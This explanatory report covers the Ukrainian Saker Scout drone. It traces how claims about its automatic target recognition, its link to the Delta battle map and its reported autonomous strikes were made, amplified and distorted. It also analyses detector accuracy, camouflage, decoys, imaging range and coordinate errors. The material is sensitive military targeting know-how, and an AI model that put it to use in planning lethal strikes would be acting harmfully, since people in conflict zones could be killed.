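# The Saker Scout drone: what was claimed for its target recognition, its link to Delta and its autonomous strikes

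## The drone, its makers and the record of what they said

The Saker Scout is a small Ukrainian quadcopter that flies reconnaissance, can drop bombs and can direct other drones to a target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced on 4 September 2023 that it had approved the Scout for use by the armed forces. The drone became known abroad for two claims about its software: that it could pick out military equipment, even under camouflage, in a camera image without human help, and that it had attacked Russian targets with no operator in control. Most of the published detail originally came from the company that makes the Scout or the ministry that approved it.

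According to Mazurenko (2023), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces will use SAKER SCOUT drones with AI*, the ministry described a system of one "flagship" reconnaissance drone and several FPV (first-person view) drones, which the flagship helps to aim. The pilot of an FPV drone steers by its camera and often flies it into the target as a bomb. The ministry said the system had a range of up to 10 km and that the drone could carry an infrared camera for night work, use inertial guidance and connect to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map and battle-management system.

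### Jamming and camouflage

Small drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. One carries commands from the pilot to the drone and video back. The other comes from navigation satellites and lets the drone work out its position. A jammer blocks either signal with radio noise. A spoofer transmits a false satellite signal so that the drone miscalculates its position.

Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian company Twist Robotics develops visual navigation system for drones*, reported an estimate by Technology Forces of Ukraine, an association of private arms producers, that electronic warfare causes about 75% of the losses of small tactical drones at the front. DroneXL (2026), citing The Times, reported that Russian jamming makes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach a target. The first figure is a share of losses, while the second is a share of drones launched. Both appeared more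 than two years after the Scout's approval, in articles about firms that sell a remedy for jamming, but they are good enough to show the scale of the problem.

Inertial navigation, the remedy in the ministry's notice, uses sensors on the drone to measure each change of speed and direction. A computer adds up these changes to estimate how far the drone has moved from its last known position. This can't be jammed because it doesn't rely on radio signals, but small errors accumulate and the estimate drifts during the flight. Inertial navigation also doesn't help a pilot who has lost video, so several Ukrainian firms turned to software that can keep tracking a target by itself. Militarnyi's *Drones with artificial intelligence will perform combat missions of the Armed Forces* mentions one such project from August 2023, at a company called AirUnit. The operator would select an object on the screen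 and automation would do the rest, at three to four times the price of an ordinary FPV drone.

Camouflage was a separate problem, and the first one Saker's developers talked about. Crews hide vehicles under trees and nets, where an operator watching a live feed can easily miss them. Software that checks every frame might spot vehicles that a tired operator overlooks.

### Saker and Twist Robotics

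The usual account of the company's origins is second-hand, from outlets that summarised a New Scientist article based on what a Saker spokesperson told the magazine in October 2023. According to DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* (2023), Saker started in 2021 to sell affordable AI to small businesses, especially vision systems for drones in sectors such as agriculture. It turned to military work after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

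An earlier account of the origin differs slightly. In July 2022 the reporter Marcin Wyrwał wrote about Ukrainian target-finding software in the Polish outlet Onet. Mezha's *Ukrainian developers use artificial intelligence for more accurate drones bombardment* summarised the article from an English Twitter thread. It traced the software to two developers who had worked on scanning objects and had begun to cooperate with the Delta team. Mezha named no company, but in September 2023 Kyiv Post identified the system in the Onet article as Saker. The two stories are compatible, since scanning objects and inspecting fields require similar skills, but neither names the founders.

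Twist Robotics, a company in the western city of Lviv, gives Saker's web address as its own on a site that matches business partners, where it also calls the Scout its flagship product. On a recruitment site, it describes the Scout as "the latest company development". The company repeated this in a job advertisement of 28 July 2025, *Embedded Developer (C++, Linux)* (2025), and added that the drone had been working on the front line for over two years. Taken literally, that means the Scout was in combat before the ministry approved it.

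These statements are good evidence that Twist Robotics is the company behind the Scout today, but they do not show what Saker was in 2023. The ministry used Saker as the name of the software, while press reports that October used it for a firm. Twist Robotics does not say in its listings whether Saker was a separate company it took over, its own earlier name or a brand. It joined the recruitment site in 2021, the year Saker was reportedly founded, but that date does not establish when Twist Robotics itself was founded. The simplest explanation is that Saker was a brand or a former name, though this is an inference.

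### The claims in order

The first claims came from the makers, in the Onet article of July 2022. According to Mezha's summary of the article, the software marked enemy equipment in the drone's video with red squares and sent the coordinates to the drone's operator and to a commander at headquarters, who then gave the order to attack. The drone could navigate without GPS. It cost $15,000 to $20,000, and its bombs cost $1,000. The developers were also working on a way to switch a drone to a one-way attack if the target was important enough, and on larger aircraft that could carry up to 20 kg as far as 50 km. Mezha's summary describes software and the various drones that carried it, and does not mention the name Scout.

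Next, the ministry, as the customer, said in a notice of 4 September 2023 that the system "independently recognises and records the coordinates" of enemy equipment and sends them to a command post, where people decide what to do. It did not claim that the drone could attack by itself. Some coverage went further. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* referred to AI-enabled "target detection and engagement", although it described only detection and the sending of coordinates. Euromaidan Press (2023), citing the news agency UNIAN, reported that the ministry had approved the Scout for mass production as well as use.

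Valerii Riabykh, director for development at the consultancy and news outlet Defense Express, took the claim further. He said on television that the complex contained several drones "capable of acting independently, identifying and destroying targets". In the same appearance, reported in Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield*, he said the Scout's main task was to enter an area, recognise a target and send attack drones there. His figures match the ministry's, and Espreso's report does not indicate that he had seen the system at work, so his remark about destroying targets is best read as an analyst's interpretation of the announcement.

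In October 2023 the maker made stronger claims, which reached most readers through summaries of New Scientist and Forbes articles. According to DailyAI, the spokesperson said that the software recognised some 64 types of military object and that the drone had already operated in autonomous mode. The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*, based on the same New Scientist article, reported that the company had confirmed tests of that mode on a "small scale". Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, a summary of the Forbes article of 17 October, added that the drone could navigate by landmarks without GPS.

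The later record consists of company profiles, which are the maker's own advertising. Twist Robotics presents the Scout as a platform for reconnaissance, strikes and relaying signals to FPV drones. An undated entry on the site NATO Exhibition calls the Scout an "open UAV drone platform" for autonomous missions and lists related software alongside it. One program detects tanks and rocket launchers in video and supposedly makes analysis 20 times faster; another sends coordinates to the artillery. The entry does not name the company, but it claims a service agreement with the Ministry of Defence, more than 1,000 users and adoption by over 300 military units. Those numbers appear to count users of the software and units that adopted it, so they are little help in estimating how many Scouts exist. The entry also mentions successful field tests with an electronic warfare unit in July 2022, but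 these seem to have been tests of a system for navigating by map.

### Range, payload and the four munitions

The specifications in these statements do not agree.

| Speaker and date | Standing | Range | Role and load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Onet, July 2022, as given by Kyiv Post | Maker | 10–15 km in one flight | Bomber with up to four munitions |
| Ministry of Defence, September 2023 | Customer | Up to 10 km | Reconnaissance drone leading several FPV drones |
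| Riabykh on Espreso | Commentator | Up to 10 km | Finds targets and sends attack drones |
| New Scientist, October 2023, as given by DailyAI and The Decoder | Press, with a company spokesperson as a source | About 12 km | Single drone carrying 3 kg |
| Twist Robotics, undated profile | Maker | Not stated | Reconnaissance, strike and relay |

The difference between 10 and 12 km may mean little. A drone's range can be the distance to the point where it must turn back, the whole distance it flies or the reach of its radio link, and the range shrinks as the load grows. Neither the ministry's notice nor the October summaries specified which kind of range they gave.

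The disagreement about the Scout's role looks larger, since a scout that guides FPV drones is a different weapon from a bomber with 3 kg of explosives. Twist Robotics' profile could reconcile the two accounts. If the airframe can do reconnaissance, strikes and relay work, the ministry described the complete set and New Scientist described one aircraft in one configuration. That would also explain why the October summaries omit the FPV drones that were so prominent in September.

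The figures given for the Scout's payload and release height, four munitions and about 100 metres, describe bombers that were flying more than a year before its approval. In September 2023, Kyiv Post quoted what the developers had told Onet the previous year, then wrote that each drone in the system could carry up to four munitions and release them from about 100 metres. The first bomb usually served as a test so that the operator could correct the aim for the second, and four were generally enough for two targets. Mezha's summary of the Onet article gives the same ratio and applies it to "some drones" in use in the summer of 2022. A separate DailyAI article then listed the four munitions and the 100 metres as features of the Scout. The Scout may well be able to do the same, but neither the ministry's notice nor the Twist Robotics profile gives those figures for it.

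### What the ministry's approval means

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence can approve a weapon in wartime without putting it through the full cycle of tests. The ministry's explanatory note, *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons*, describes two routes. Adoption into service is the slow, peacetime route, in which the state commissions a weapon, sets the requirements and puts the result through several stages of trials, which can take years. Authorisation for operational use is the wartime route, which relies on the developer's own results. The note gives the example of a rifle barrel that has to withstand at least 10,000 shots. For adoption into service, testers would fire it in heat, cold and dirt until they were satisfied. For authorisation, the ministry can accept the developer's results if they confirm the stated specifications.

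The Scout went through a fast approval procedure. The ministry described the approval as admitting the drone to operation, and Charter 97's *AFU Start Using Ukrainian Drone With Artificial Intelligence* quotes it as crediting its Accelerator, an office within the ministry, with making the procedure "as quick as possible". Ukraine already had a legal basis for buying Ukrainian drones quickly. Its Ministry of Defence's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)* lists a government resolution of 24 March 2023 that set up a pilot project for procuring them.

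Codification comes before authorisation and enters a product in the supply catalogue so that the state can buy it. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples* sets out the steps. The manufacturer writes a test programme, carries out the tests and submits a report with a protocol for each characteristic it has declared. A temporary commission compares the results with the declared characteristics and recommends for or against codification. If codification succeeds, the product receives a NATO catalogue number. These rules are a later version, and the details may have differed in September 2023, when the ministry was still shortening a process that had once taken months.

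Approval is therefore some evidence, because it suggests that officials had seen test results of some kind. But the procedure does not require anyone to publish those results. Militarnyi listed the Scout's features as "declared capabilities" and noted that the ministry had disclosed no further details. The notice does not specify whether the makers had to prove target recognition, or what success rate would have counted as proof.

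### The Saker Hunter

A larger aircraft now also carries the Saker name. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils Saker Hunter drone with transport and strike capabilities* (2026) reported on 21 March that the chief executive of Twist Robotics had announced the codification of the Saker Hunter. It can carry up to 5 kg as far as 50 km, release the load and return. It can also stay in the air for up to three hours as a relay, or carry two FPV drones up to 40 km as a mothership. Each aircraft costs 336,000 hryvnias, and buyers can pre-order it on the marketplace of Brave1, the state's defence technology programme. The company says that the Hunter flew more than 50,000 km in combat conditions in 2025, which would mean that it too was in use at the front well before it was codified.

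The government had just reduced that paperwork further. On 2 March 2026 it changed the rules so that manufacturers approve their own technical specifications, as the law firm note Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* explains. For tactical drones, the maker's own quality certificate is now enough at the time of purchase. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense simplifies codification* adds that the manufacturer is fully responsible for the contents of the specifications. RBC-Ukraine does not mention whether the Hunter was codified under the old rules or the new.

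The Hunter navigates with Oscar, a module that compares the ground below with a stored map and sends the resulting position to the autopilot as if it were a GPS signal. Twist Robotics told Technology Forces of Ukraine that Oscar is accurate to within 20 metres, that its error does not grow during the flight, and that aircraft fitted with it have flown more than 500,000 km (Levytska, January 2026). If the error does not grow, Oscar removes the main weakness of purely inertial navigation.

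Twist Robotics also sells training software and a multirotor relay that extends the controllable range of fixed-wing drones to about 40 km or more. Militarnyi's *Twist Robotics Unveils Anti-Drone Version of Obriy Simulator* describes one of its training products, a simulator for shooting down long-range drones. RBC-Ukraine's account of the Hunter describes autonomous navigation, in which the drone flies a route set by the operator and returns. It does not mention automatic target recognition, the Scout's chief selling point in 2023. The company still does some work in that field, as dev.ua's *Ukrainian Twist Robotics introduced a repeater for aircraft drones* lists guidance and target tracking among the systems it designs itself.

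## Recognising military equipment, including camouflaged vehicles

The oldest claim about Saker's software is that it finds vehicles in drone video that an operator would miss. The military term for this is automatic target recognition. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, divides it into three steps. The software detects an object, classifies it, and tracks it from frame to frame.

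### From camera frame to alert

A video camera typically takes about 30 still frames a second. The software passes each frame through a detector, a neural network trained on labelled photographs to recognise tanks, trucks and rocket launchers. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is useful for ranking detections, but it can be read as the probability that the label is right only if the developers have checked the scores against real results and adjusted them.

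The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, such as bushes and sheds, but also more real vehicles. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), led from Fuzhou University in China, describes a system with an ordinary threshold of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75 for objects that only one of its three cameras had picked out.

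In 2022, Saker's software showed the operator the remaining boxes as red squares on the video. An October 2023 DroneXL article, which drew on Forbes, describes the software highlighting enemy positions and the Scout pointing out targets, which FPV teams then verify manually and attack.

### Companion products and the onboard computer

The fullest description of the company's software is the exhibitor profile on NATO Exhibition, but most of it covers products other than the Scout. The recognition program is an app called On the Palm (*Na Doloni* in Ukrainian), which also looks for "hidden targets". The makers say it makes analysis 20 times faster, but the profile gives no baseline for that figure, which also doesn't measure how many vehicles the app finds.

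A separate product handles training. A customer supplies a few videos, and within a few minutes the system generates a set of training images and a model for that case. People only have to check the results by eye. This fits what CSIS found across the Ukrainian industry, where firms prefer small models trained on small datasets because they run on cheap chips and developers can update them quickly. But a few videos show only a few vehicles, in one season and against one kind of background, so a model trained on them may do well in those conditions and badly elsewhere.

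The profile also lists an onboard module that processes video in real time using a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and Coral AI hardware, Google's line of small neural-network accelerators. This is plausible for a low-cost drone, since Reuters reported in July 2024 that running AI programs on a Raspberry Pi could keep costs down. But the profile mentions the Scout only in its closing line and doesn't name it as the aircraft that carries the module.

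The 3,000 hours of video a month is also a company total. Divided among the 1,000 users in the same list, it is about three hours each, which suggests that many users ran the software only occasionally. The Scout probably uses some version of the same recognition software, since the company already had it.

### The 64-type claim

The Scout's developers said that its software "can currently recognize 64 different types of 'military object'", in DroneXL's wording. This is the best-known number about the drone, and most readers got it second-hand. The Decoder took it from New Scientist.

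The figure of 64 is the number of labels the software could assign to objects. The company does not appear to have published the list, so it is unclear whether "military object" included guns and trenches as well as vehicles, or whether two versions of one tank counted as two types. One model may have used all 64 labels, or they may have been divided among several smaller models. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because each added label gives the detector another type to confuse with similar ones, and developers will have few photographs of the rarer vehicles to train it on.

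The claim also changed as it spread. DroneXL's article opens by describing a drone that finds and attacks 64 types of "Russian military equipment", but the quotation further down mentions neither attacking nor Russia.

It would have been more useful to know the software's recall (the share of the real targets present that it finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real targets). Both depend on the distance, the weather and the images used for testing, and a developer can get flattering results by testing on clear pictures that resemble the training set. CSIS notes that fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective.

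A hypothetical example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose the software examines 2,000 objects during a flight, 20 of which are real targets. With a recall of 90%, it detects 18 of them and misses two. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 1,980 objects, the operator receives about 20 false alerts along with the 18 real ones, a precision of about 48%. Yet the software has classified almost 99% of the 2,000 objects correctly, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure.

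Precision falls as targets get rarer. If only two of the 2,000 objects were real targets, the same software would produce about two true detections and 20 false ones, a precision of around 8%.

Such a tool may still help an operator, who would have to look at 38 pictures instead of 2,000. Errors are more serious if a detection can trigger an attack. Samuel Bendett, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that AI drones would probably need a human in the loop to prevent errors in target selection.

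### Distance

A detector can only use the pixels that an object covers, and their number falls quickly with distance. For a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree horizontal field of view, the width of the scene is twice the distance multiplied by the tangent of 30 degrees. At 300 m, the scene is about 346 m wide, so each metre covers between five and six pixels. The table gives the result for a tank 7 m long, seen side-on.

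| Distance | Width of the scene | Length of the tank in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 346 m | 39 pixels |
| 1 km | 1,155 m | 12 pixels |
| 2 km | 2,309 m | 6 pixels |

When the tank is 39 pixels long, its turret and gun barrel may be visible. At 12 pixels it is a small blotch, which the software might recognise as a vehicle without being able to tell the type. Software on a small computer may shrink each frame to save time, and in a frame reduced to 640 pixels wide, the tank at 1 km would be about four pixels long.

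A zoom lens recovers the detail by narrowing the view. At 1 km, a 20-degree view brings the tank back to about 38 pixels but covers a strip only 353 m wide, so the drone needs more passes to search the same ground.

CSIS reports that the recognition range of Ukrainian systems in general has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. One of its examples is ZIR, a module for strike drones that is supposed to detect targets and lock on to them from 1 km. The arithmetic suggests that the longer ranges either need a field of view narrower than 60 degrees or refer to locking on to a vehicle rather than identifying its type. CSIS does not give the recall at any of these distances.

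There is no comparable figure for the Scout. Its published specifications give a flight or operating range of 10 to 12 km, but a drone that far from its pilot may still have to come within a few hundred metres of a tank to recognise it.

### Friend, foe, decoy or wreck

Correctly identifying a vehicle's type doesn't show which side is using it. Ukraine and Russia both inherited Soviet equipment, and both use versions of the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry carrier and the Grad rocket launcher. Each side has also captured and reused the other's vehicles. Crews paint identifying marks on vehicles, but with the camera described above, a mark one metre across would cover five or six pixels at 300 m and fewer than two at 1 km. A person or a computer therefore needs other information, such as which side of the front line the vehicle is on and where friendly units are. This is the main difficulty with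 DroneXL's phrase "Russian military equipment", because recognising a vehicle's type is much easier than recognising which side it belongs to.

Decoys also make recognition harder. According to CSIS, both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse operators as well as software. Developers can train a detector on decoys if they have enough pictures of them, and Wang and colleagues labelled plastic and metal tanks separately. An engineer at The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, told WhoWhatWhy that its system could already distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank. He was describing his own firm's product, and the article gives no error rate for this ability.

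Wrecks pose a different problem. A test would normally count "tank" as the correct label for a burnt-out tank, even though the detection is useless to a commander. Thermal cameras can help. CSIS describes one on the American Skydio X10D drone that lets operators judge whether a vehicle was running recently or has been abandoned. The Scout can also carry an infrared camera, but a working tank that has stood all night with its engine off may look as cold as a wreck.

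In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said that drones with machine vision still needed people to distinguish targets. It was writing mainly about drones that memorise a target's image and follow it, so its assessment doesn't refute the claim that a reconnaissance drone could label vehicles. But the assessment does make it less likely that reliable recognition without human help was routine at the front in 2023.

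### The camouflage claim

The developers made their boldest statement to Onet in July 2022. Kyiv Post quotes them as saying that artificial intelligence "never misses a hidden enemy", whether under trees or camouflage nets. Taken literally, this means 100% recall, which no real detector achieves in varied conditions except by marking almost everything it is shown. The developers added that the software might identify several targets and leave the final decision to commanding officers.

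The Ministry of Defence was more careful. In the notice that Mazurenko quotes, it said only that the system recognises enemy equipment "(even camouflaged)" and that an operator's eye cannot always catch every detail. The claim about camouflage would be true even if the system found some camouflaged vehicles and missed many others.

Software should help people spot camouflaged vehicles, because it does not get tired and can pick out what a net leaves visible, such as a straight edge, a shadow or a set of tracks. But it cannot find a tank under a solid roof or a dense canopy, because an ordinary image shows no trace of it.

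CSIS states in its main findings that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Elsewhere, it lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges for target recognition and mentions difficulties in tracking camouflaged targets. These statements are easier to reconcile if a model works only until crews change how they hide their vehicles. Developers then have to retrain it, which CSIS says they do frequently. The ministry's Avengers team, which makes recognition software for Delta, keeps a separate set of test images that includes tanks in bushes and under nets, but CSIS gives no scores from it.

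In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on photographs of real vehicles with and without camouflage. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds the objects, draws accurate boxes around them and labels them correctly. The score fell from 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage to 56.8 on those with it. It was lowest for vehicles camouflaged with branches and other foliage, at 54.1, followed by those under nets, at 60.4.

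The group recovered some of the loss by changing the training photographs. Using an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of them raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles of any kind.

Most of these were close-up photographs taken from the ground, with the vehicle plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was therefore telling similar types apart, which is directly relevant to the 64-type claim. Camouflage covers the details that distinguish one tank from another, so a system might still detect camouflaged vehicles but misidentify many of them.

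Wang and colleagues ran a test closer to the Scout's task, using cameras on a drone and small targets. They compared a thermal infrared camera, a multispectral camera, which divides light into many narrow bands, and a polarisation camera, which can bring out the edges and surfaces of man-made objects. The polarisation camera did best on its own, detecting 62% of the camouflaged vehicles with a precision of 92%. The infrared camera detected 52%, with a precision of 87%. In one example it failed on a metal tank, because metal gives off relatively little infrared radiation and reflects that of its surroundings. All three cameras together detected 70%, with a precision of 90%.

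That still leaves three vehicles in ten undetected, even though the conditions were favourable. The training and test images came from the same collection and showed the same five kinds of vehicle. The targets covered between 0.014% and 0.031% of the polarisation image, equivalent to a square roughly 26 to 39 pixels on each side. That is about as large as the tank at 300 m in the example above and much larger than the one at 1 km. The system also ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is far more powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4. The group did not report results for an ordinary colour camera. Neither study tested the Scout, but given these results, the claim that it "never misses" is not credible.

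Clarity, a more modest use of the same idea, is in service. *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, September 2025) describes how it examines photographs after the drone has landed. Each flight brings back 1,500 to 2,000 high-quality images of an area up to 20 km deep. Clarity's makers say that analysts need up to six hours to go through them and that Clarity needs 20 to 30 minutes. By those figures it is 12 to 18 times faster, which makes the 20-fold claim for On the Palm plausible.

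Clarity flags camouflaged objects and also traces that suggest an enemy presence. The company trained it on 100,000 images from open sources, YouTube in particular. A person still writes the final report, to avoid errors and omissions. Because Clarity analyses images after the flight, it has sharper pictures and more time than it would with live video, but a vehicle may have moved before anyone acts on the report.

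### The rise from 50% to 80%

On 13 October 2024, Defense Mirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) reported that the Scout had raised Ukrainian drones' hit rate from 50% earlier that year to 80%.

The 80% figure comes from a July 2024 Reuters article that does not mention the Scout. In it, Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could hit their targets around 80% of the time. He said that most FPV units were hitting theirs 30–50% of the time, that new pilots might manage only 10%, and that hit rates were constantly falling.

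The prediction then appeared in a think-tank report, *Military lessons for NATO from the Russia-Ukraine war* (Kirichenko, 2024), published with the Henry Jackson Society in London four days before the Defense Mirror article. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's digital forces eclipse NATO arms* (2024), an account of that report, presents the 80% as Brave1's prediction for FPV drones. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* covers the same report in wording that often matches Defense Mirror's almost exactly. It describes the Scout in one passage and gives the 80% for "robot drones" in another, without connecting them. Defense Mirror applied the 80% to the Scout and reported it as already achieved. On 1 November, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor still gave the 80% as a prediction.

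The figure is a hit rate, the share of drones that reach their targets, so it wouldn't measure recognition even if it had been about the Scout. Makarchuk expected the gain in strike drones that could keep going after jamming had cut off the pilot. By March 2025 developers were claiming to have achieved 80%. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes article, contrasted that claim with the mixed results of tests by the commander of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit.

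## Passing detections to the Delta system

When recognition software finds a vehicle, it marks it with a box on one operator's screen. A gun crew several kilometres away cannot use that detection until a person or a program converts it into a position on a map the crew can see. In Ukraine that map is usually Delta, and the ministry listed a possible link to it among the Scout's features when it approved the drone.

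### From a volunteers' map to a military network

Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began flying commercial drones for the Ukrainian army in 2014, during the war against Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas. The group lost all its drones to Russian electronic warfare during the fighting for Donetsk airport in 2015, according to *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие*, a Russian-language history by Legalov and Baryshnikov for the broadcaster Current Time. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder, told the New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, that even when drones got through, each sighting reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before the guns could fire. The group created a shared digital map to solve this problem.

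Work on Delta started in 2016, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors and weapons). Honchar said that the army clung to paper maps for years. It recruited some of the volunteers, disbanded their unit in 2020, and accepted Delta only after the 2022 invasion. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, the year it approved the Scout. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta and called it "the only source for all data exchange", according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

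A user opens the map in a web browser or phone app and sees layers of symbols for trenches, vehicles, jamming stations and friendly drones. Clicking a symbol shows a picture, a classification and the name or handle of whoever reported it, so another unit can message that person to ask whether a vehicle is still there. What each user sees depends on rank and task. Drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance troops supply data, but people make most of the entries. CSIS reports that military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month by late 2024.

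Méheut and Konovalova watched a target pass through the system at a regiment's underground command post. Software put a red frame around a Russian soldier in a drone's video, and a duty officer typed in the coordinates. A diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that the first artillery round now came three to five minutes after a report, down from at least 20.

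### Turning a picture into a coordinate

The coordinates that the duty officer typed in had already been calculated. A drone's software calculates an object's coordinates from the drone's own position and height, the compass direction in which the camera is pointing, and the angle at which the camera looks down. These define a line from the lens through the object in the picture, and the coordinates are those of the point where that line meets the ground. Even a basic commercial drone has the necessary sensors, which the Australian Army Research Centre lists as GPS, a barometer, a magnetometer and a camera gimbal.

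Each sensor adds some error. If a drone is 200 m up and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the object at the centre of the picture is 200 ÷ tan 30°, or about 346 m, away horizontally over flat ground. If the true angle is 31 degrees, the distance is 333 m, so an error of one degree moves the point by about 14 m. One degree of compass error moves it about 6 m sideways. If the target stands on a rise 10 m higher than the software assumes, the calculated point lies 17 m beyond it.

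The drone may also be wrong about where it is. In its exhibitor profile at NATO Exhibition, Saker's maker gives an accuracy of up to 30 m for the map-based navigation that substitutes for GPS. Independent errors partly cancel, so they are usually combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. A position error of 30 m and a camera-angle error of 14 m therefore give √(30² + 14²), or about 33 m.

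The error is much larger at a flatter viewing angle. When the same drone views a vehicle 1 km away, a one-degree error in the camera angle shifts the estimated position by roughly 90 m, so a detector that works at long range may still give inaccurate coordinates.

The July 2022 reports claimed greater accuracy. Mezha's summary of the Onet article calls the coordinates "exact", although these drones flew without GPS, which is when their own position is least certain. The maker's profile claims only an accuracy of up to 50 m for its companion app, FireFly, in which a pilot clicks on a target on the screen to send its coordinates to the artillery. The 33 m error in the example is within that limit. An error of this size matters little to an FPV pilot, who can look for the tank on arrival, or to gunners who correct their fire after the first shell, but it is far too large for hitting a vehicle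 7 m long without further observation.

FireFly sends its coordinates to Kropyva ("Nettle"), a separate battle-management system that first became popular with artillery units. According to CSIS, Kropyva and Delta exchange data but "are not fully integrated". A target that a pilot enters in one may therefore be missing from the other.

Once the software has a coordinate, it can send a short message with the position, the time, a label and perhaps a picture. The receiving system turns this into a marker, but in current Ukrainian practice a person usually checks the detection first. James Andreasen, an American army pilot who spent six months with the US-led group that coordinates aid to Ukraine, described the procedure for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When an alert flashes beside a video feed, a reviewer examines the object and labels it only as precisely as the picture allows,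 sometimes just as "car" or "unknown". The reviewer then publishes it to a Delta layer. The commander responsible for that area decides whether to attack, often without having to ask a higher headquarters.

### Three claims about the Scout and Delta

Press reports conflated three statements about the Scout's place in this process. The earliest concerned the developers, who in 2022 had begun "to cooperate with the military initiative Delta", in Mezha's words. The ministry had not yet taken over Delta, and cooperation could have meant anything from advice to shared footage. Neither Mezha's summary nor the Onet passage quoted by Kyiv Post says that the coordinates reached headquarters through Delta. The evidence for the cooperation is what the developers told a reporter. Their account is believable, since a young company working on target recognition had good reason to talk to the people building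 the army's target map.

In Mazurenko's translation, the ministry said in September 2023 that the drone "can be integrated" into all the armed forces' situational awareness systems, including Delta. Militarnyi and Shephard Media use the same words. This is a claim about compatibility, and software can be compatible with Delta before any unit has connected the two. The ministry gave no test result, but this is still the best supported of the three claims because the ministry had become Delta's owner and was well placed to judge.

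The strongest version appeared the same day. Mezha wrote that Saker "is integrated" into these systems, RBC-Ukraine's *Ministry of Defense demonstrated Ukrainian drone with artificial intelligence* (2023) that it "integrates" into them, and Kyiv Post that it does so "seamlessly". All three were reporting the same ministry statement, so the difference may only reflect how a translator rendered the verb. Valerii Riabykh of Defense Express then told Espreso that the Scout could "automatically transfer data" to Delta. He seems to have combined two separate points in the notice, the immediate transmission of coordinates to a command post and the possible integration with Delta. Curto News' *Ukraine's AI Drones Seek and Attack Without Human Supervision*, which later retold the October coverage, stated the integration as fact. None of these accounts cites a soldier who had seen a Scout's detections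 appear on the map.

"Integrated" can mean only that a drone's flights are planned in Delta. In an interview reported in UNN's *The Ministry of Defense announced the timing of integration of drones*, deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko said that different types of drone would soon be integrated into Delta. She was talking about a flight-planning tool that would let the military see where its drones were and reduce losses to friendly fire. Delta's planning tool, Mission Control, looks much like a spreadsheet, and operators enter the time, place and purpose of each flight. A drone can appear there without sending Delta any detections. Frag Out! Magazine states that every drone from a Ukrainian defence company is integrated with Delta. If that is true in this weaker sense, the Scout's integration was not unusual.

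The maker's exhibitor profile describes in detail only one route for coordinates, FireFly's, which starts with a pilot's click and ends in Kropyva. The profile does not mention Delta.

### Sending data through jamming

The ministry claimed in its notice that the drone offered both immediate reporting and resistance to electronic warfare, which are hard to combine. Inertial guidance may keep the drone on course during jamming, but its detections still have to travel by radio to the ground station and then over the internet to Delta's servers, which are abroad. Starlink satellite terminals have made the internet link fairly dependable. Jamming at the front mainly threatens the radio link, and when that link goes down, neither the pilot nor Delta receives anything until it is restored.

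If jamming blocks only GPS, the drone may still be able to send detections by radio. But it has to estimate its own position, and any error in that estimate carries over to the marker's position.

Sending less data can partly overcome a weak or jammed link. The maker's profile claims that spotting targets on board "enables limited radio transmission". A modest video stream of 2 megabits per second uses 250,000 bytes every second, while a label, a time and a coordinate fit into 100 bytes. The drone can repeat a message that small until one copy gets through, although a jammer that blocks the channel completely will still stop it.

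Without the picture, a reviewer also has nothing to check. The reviewer in Andreasen's account looks at an image before publishing anything, but a bare message would contain only the word "tank" and a coordinate. This is a serious loss because detectors easily mistake decoys and wrecks for working vehicles. A small, compressed still would restore the check but make the message perhaps a few hundred times longer.

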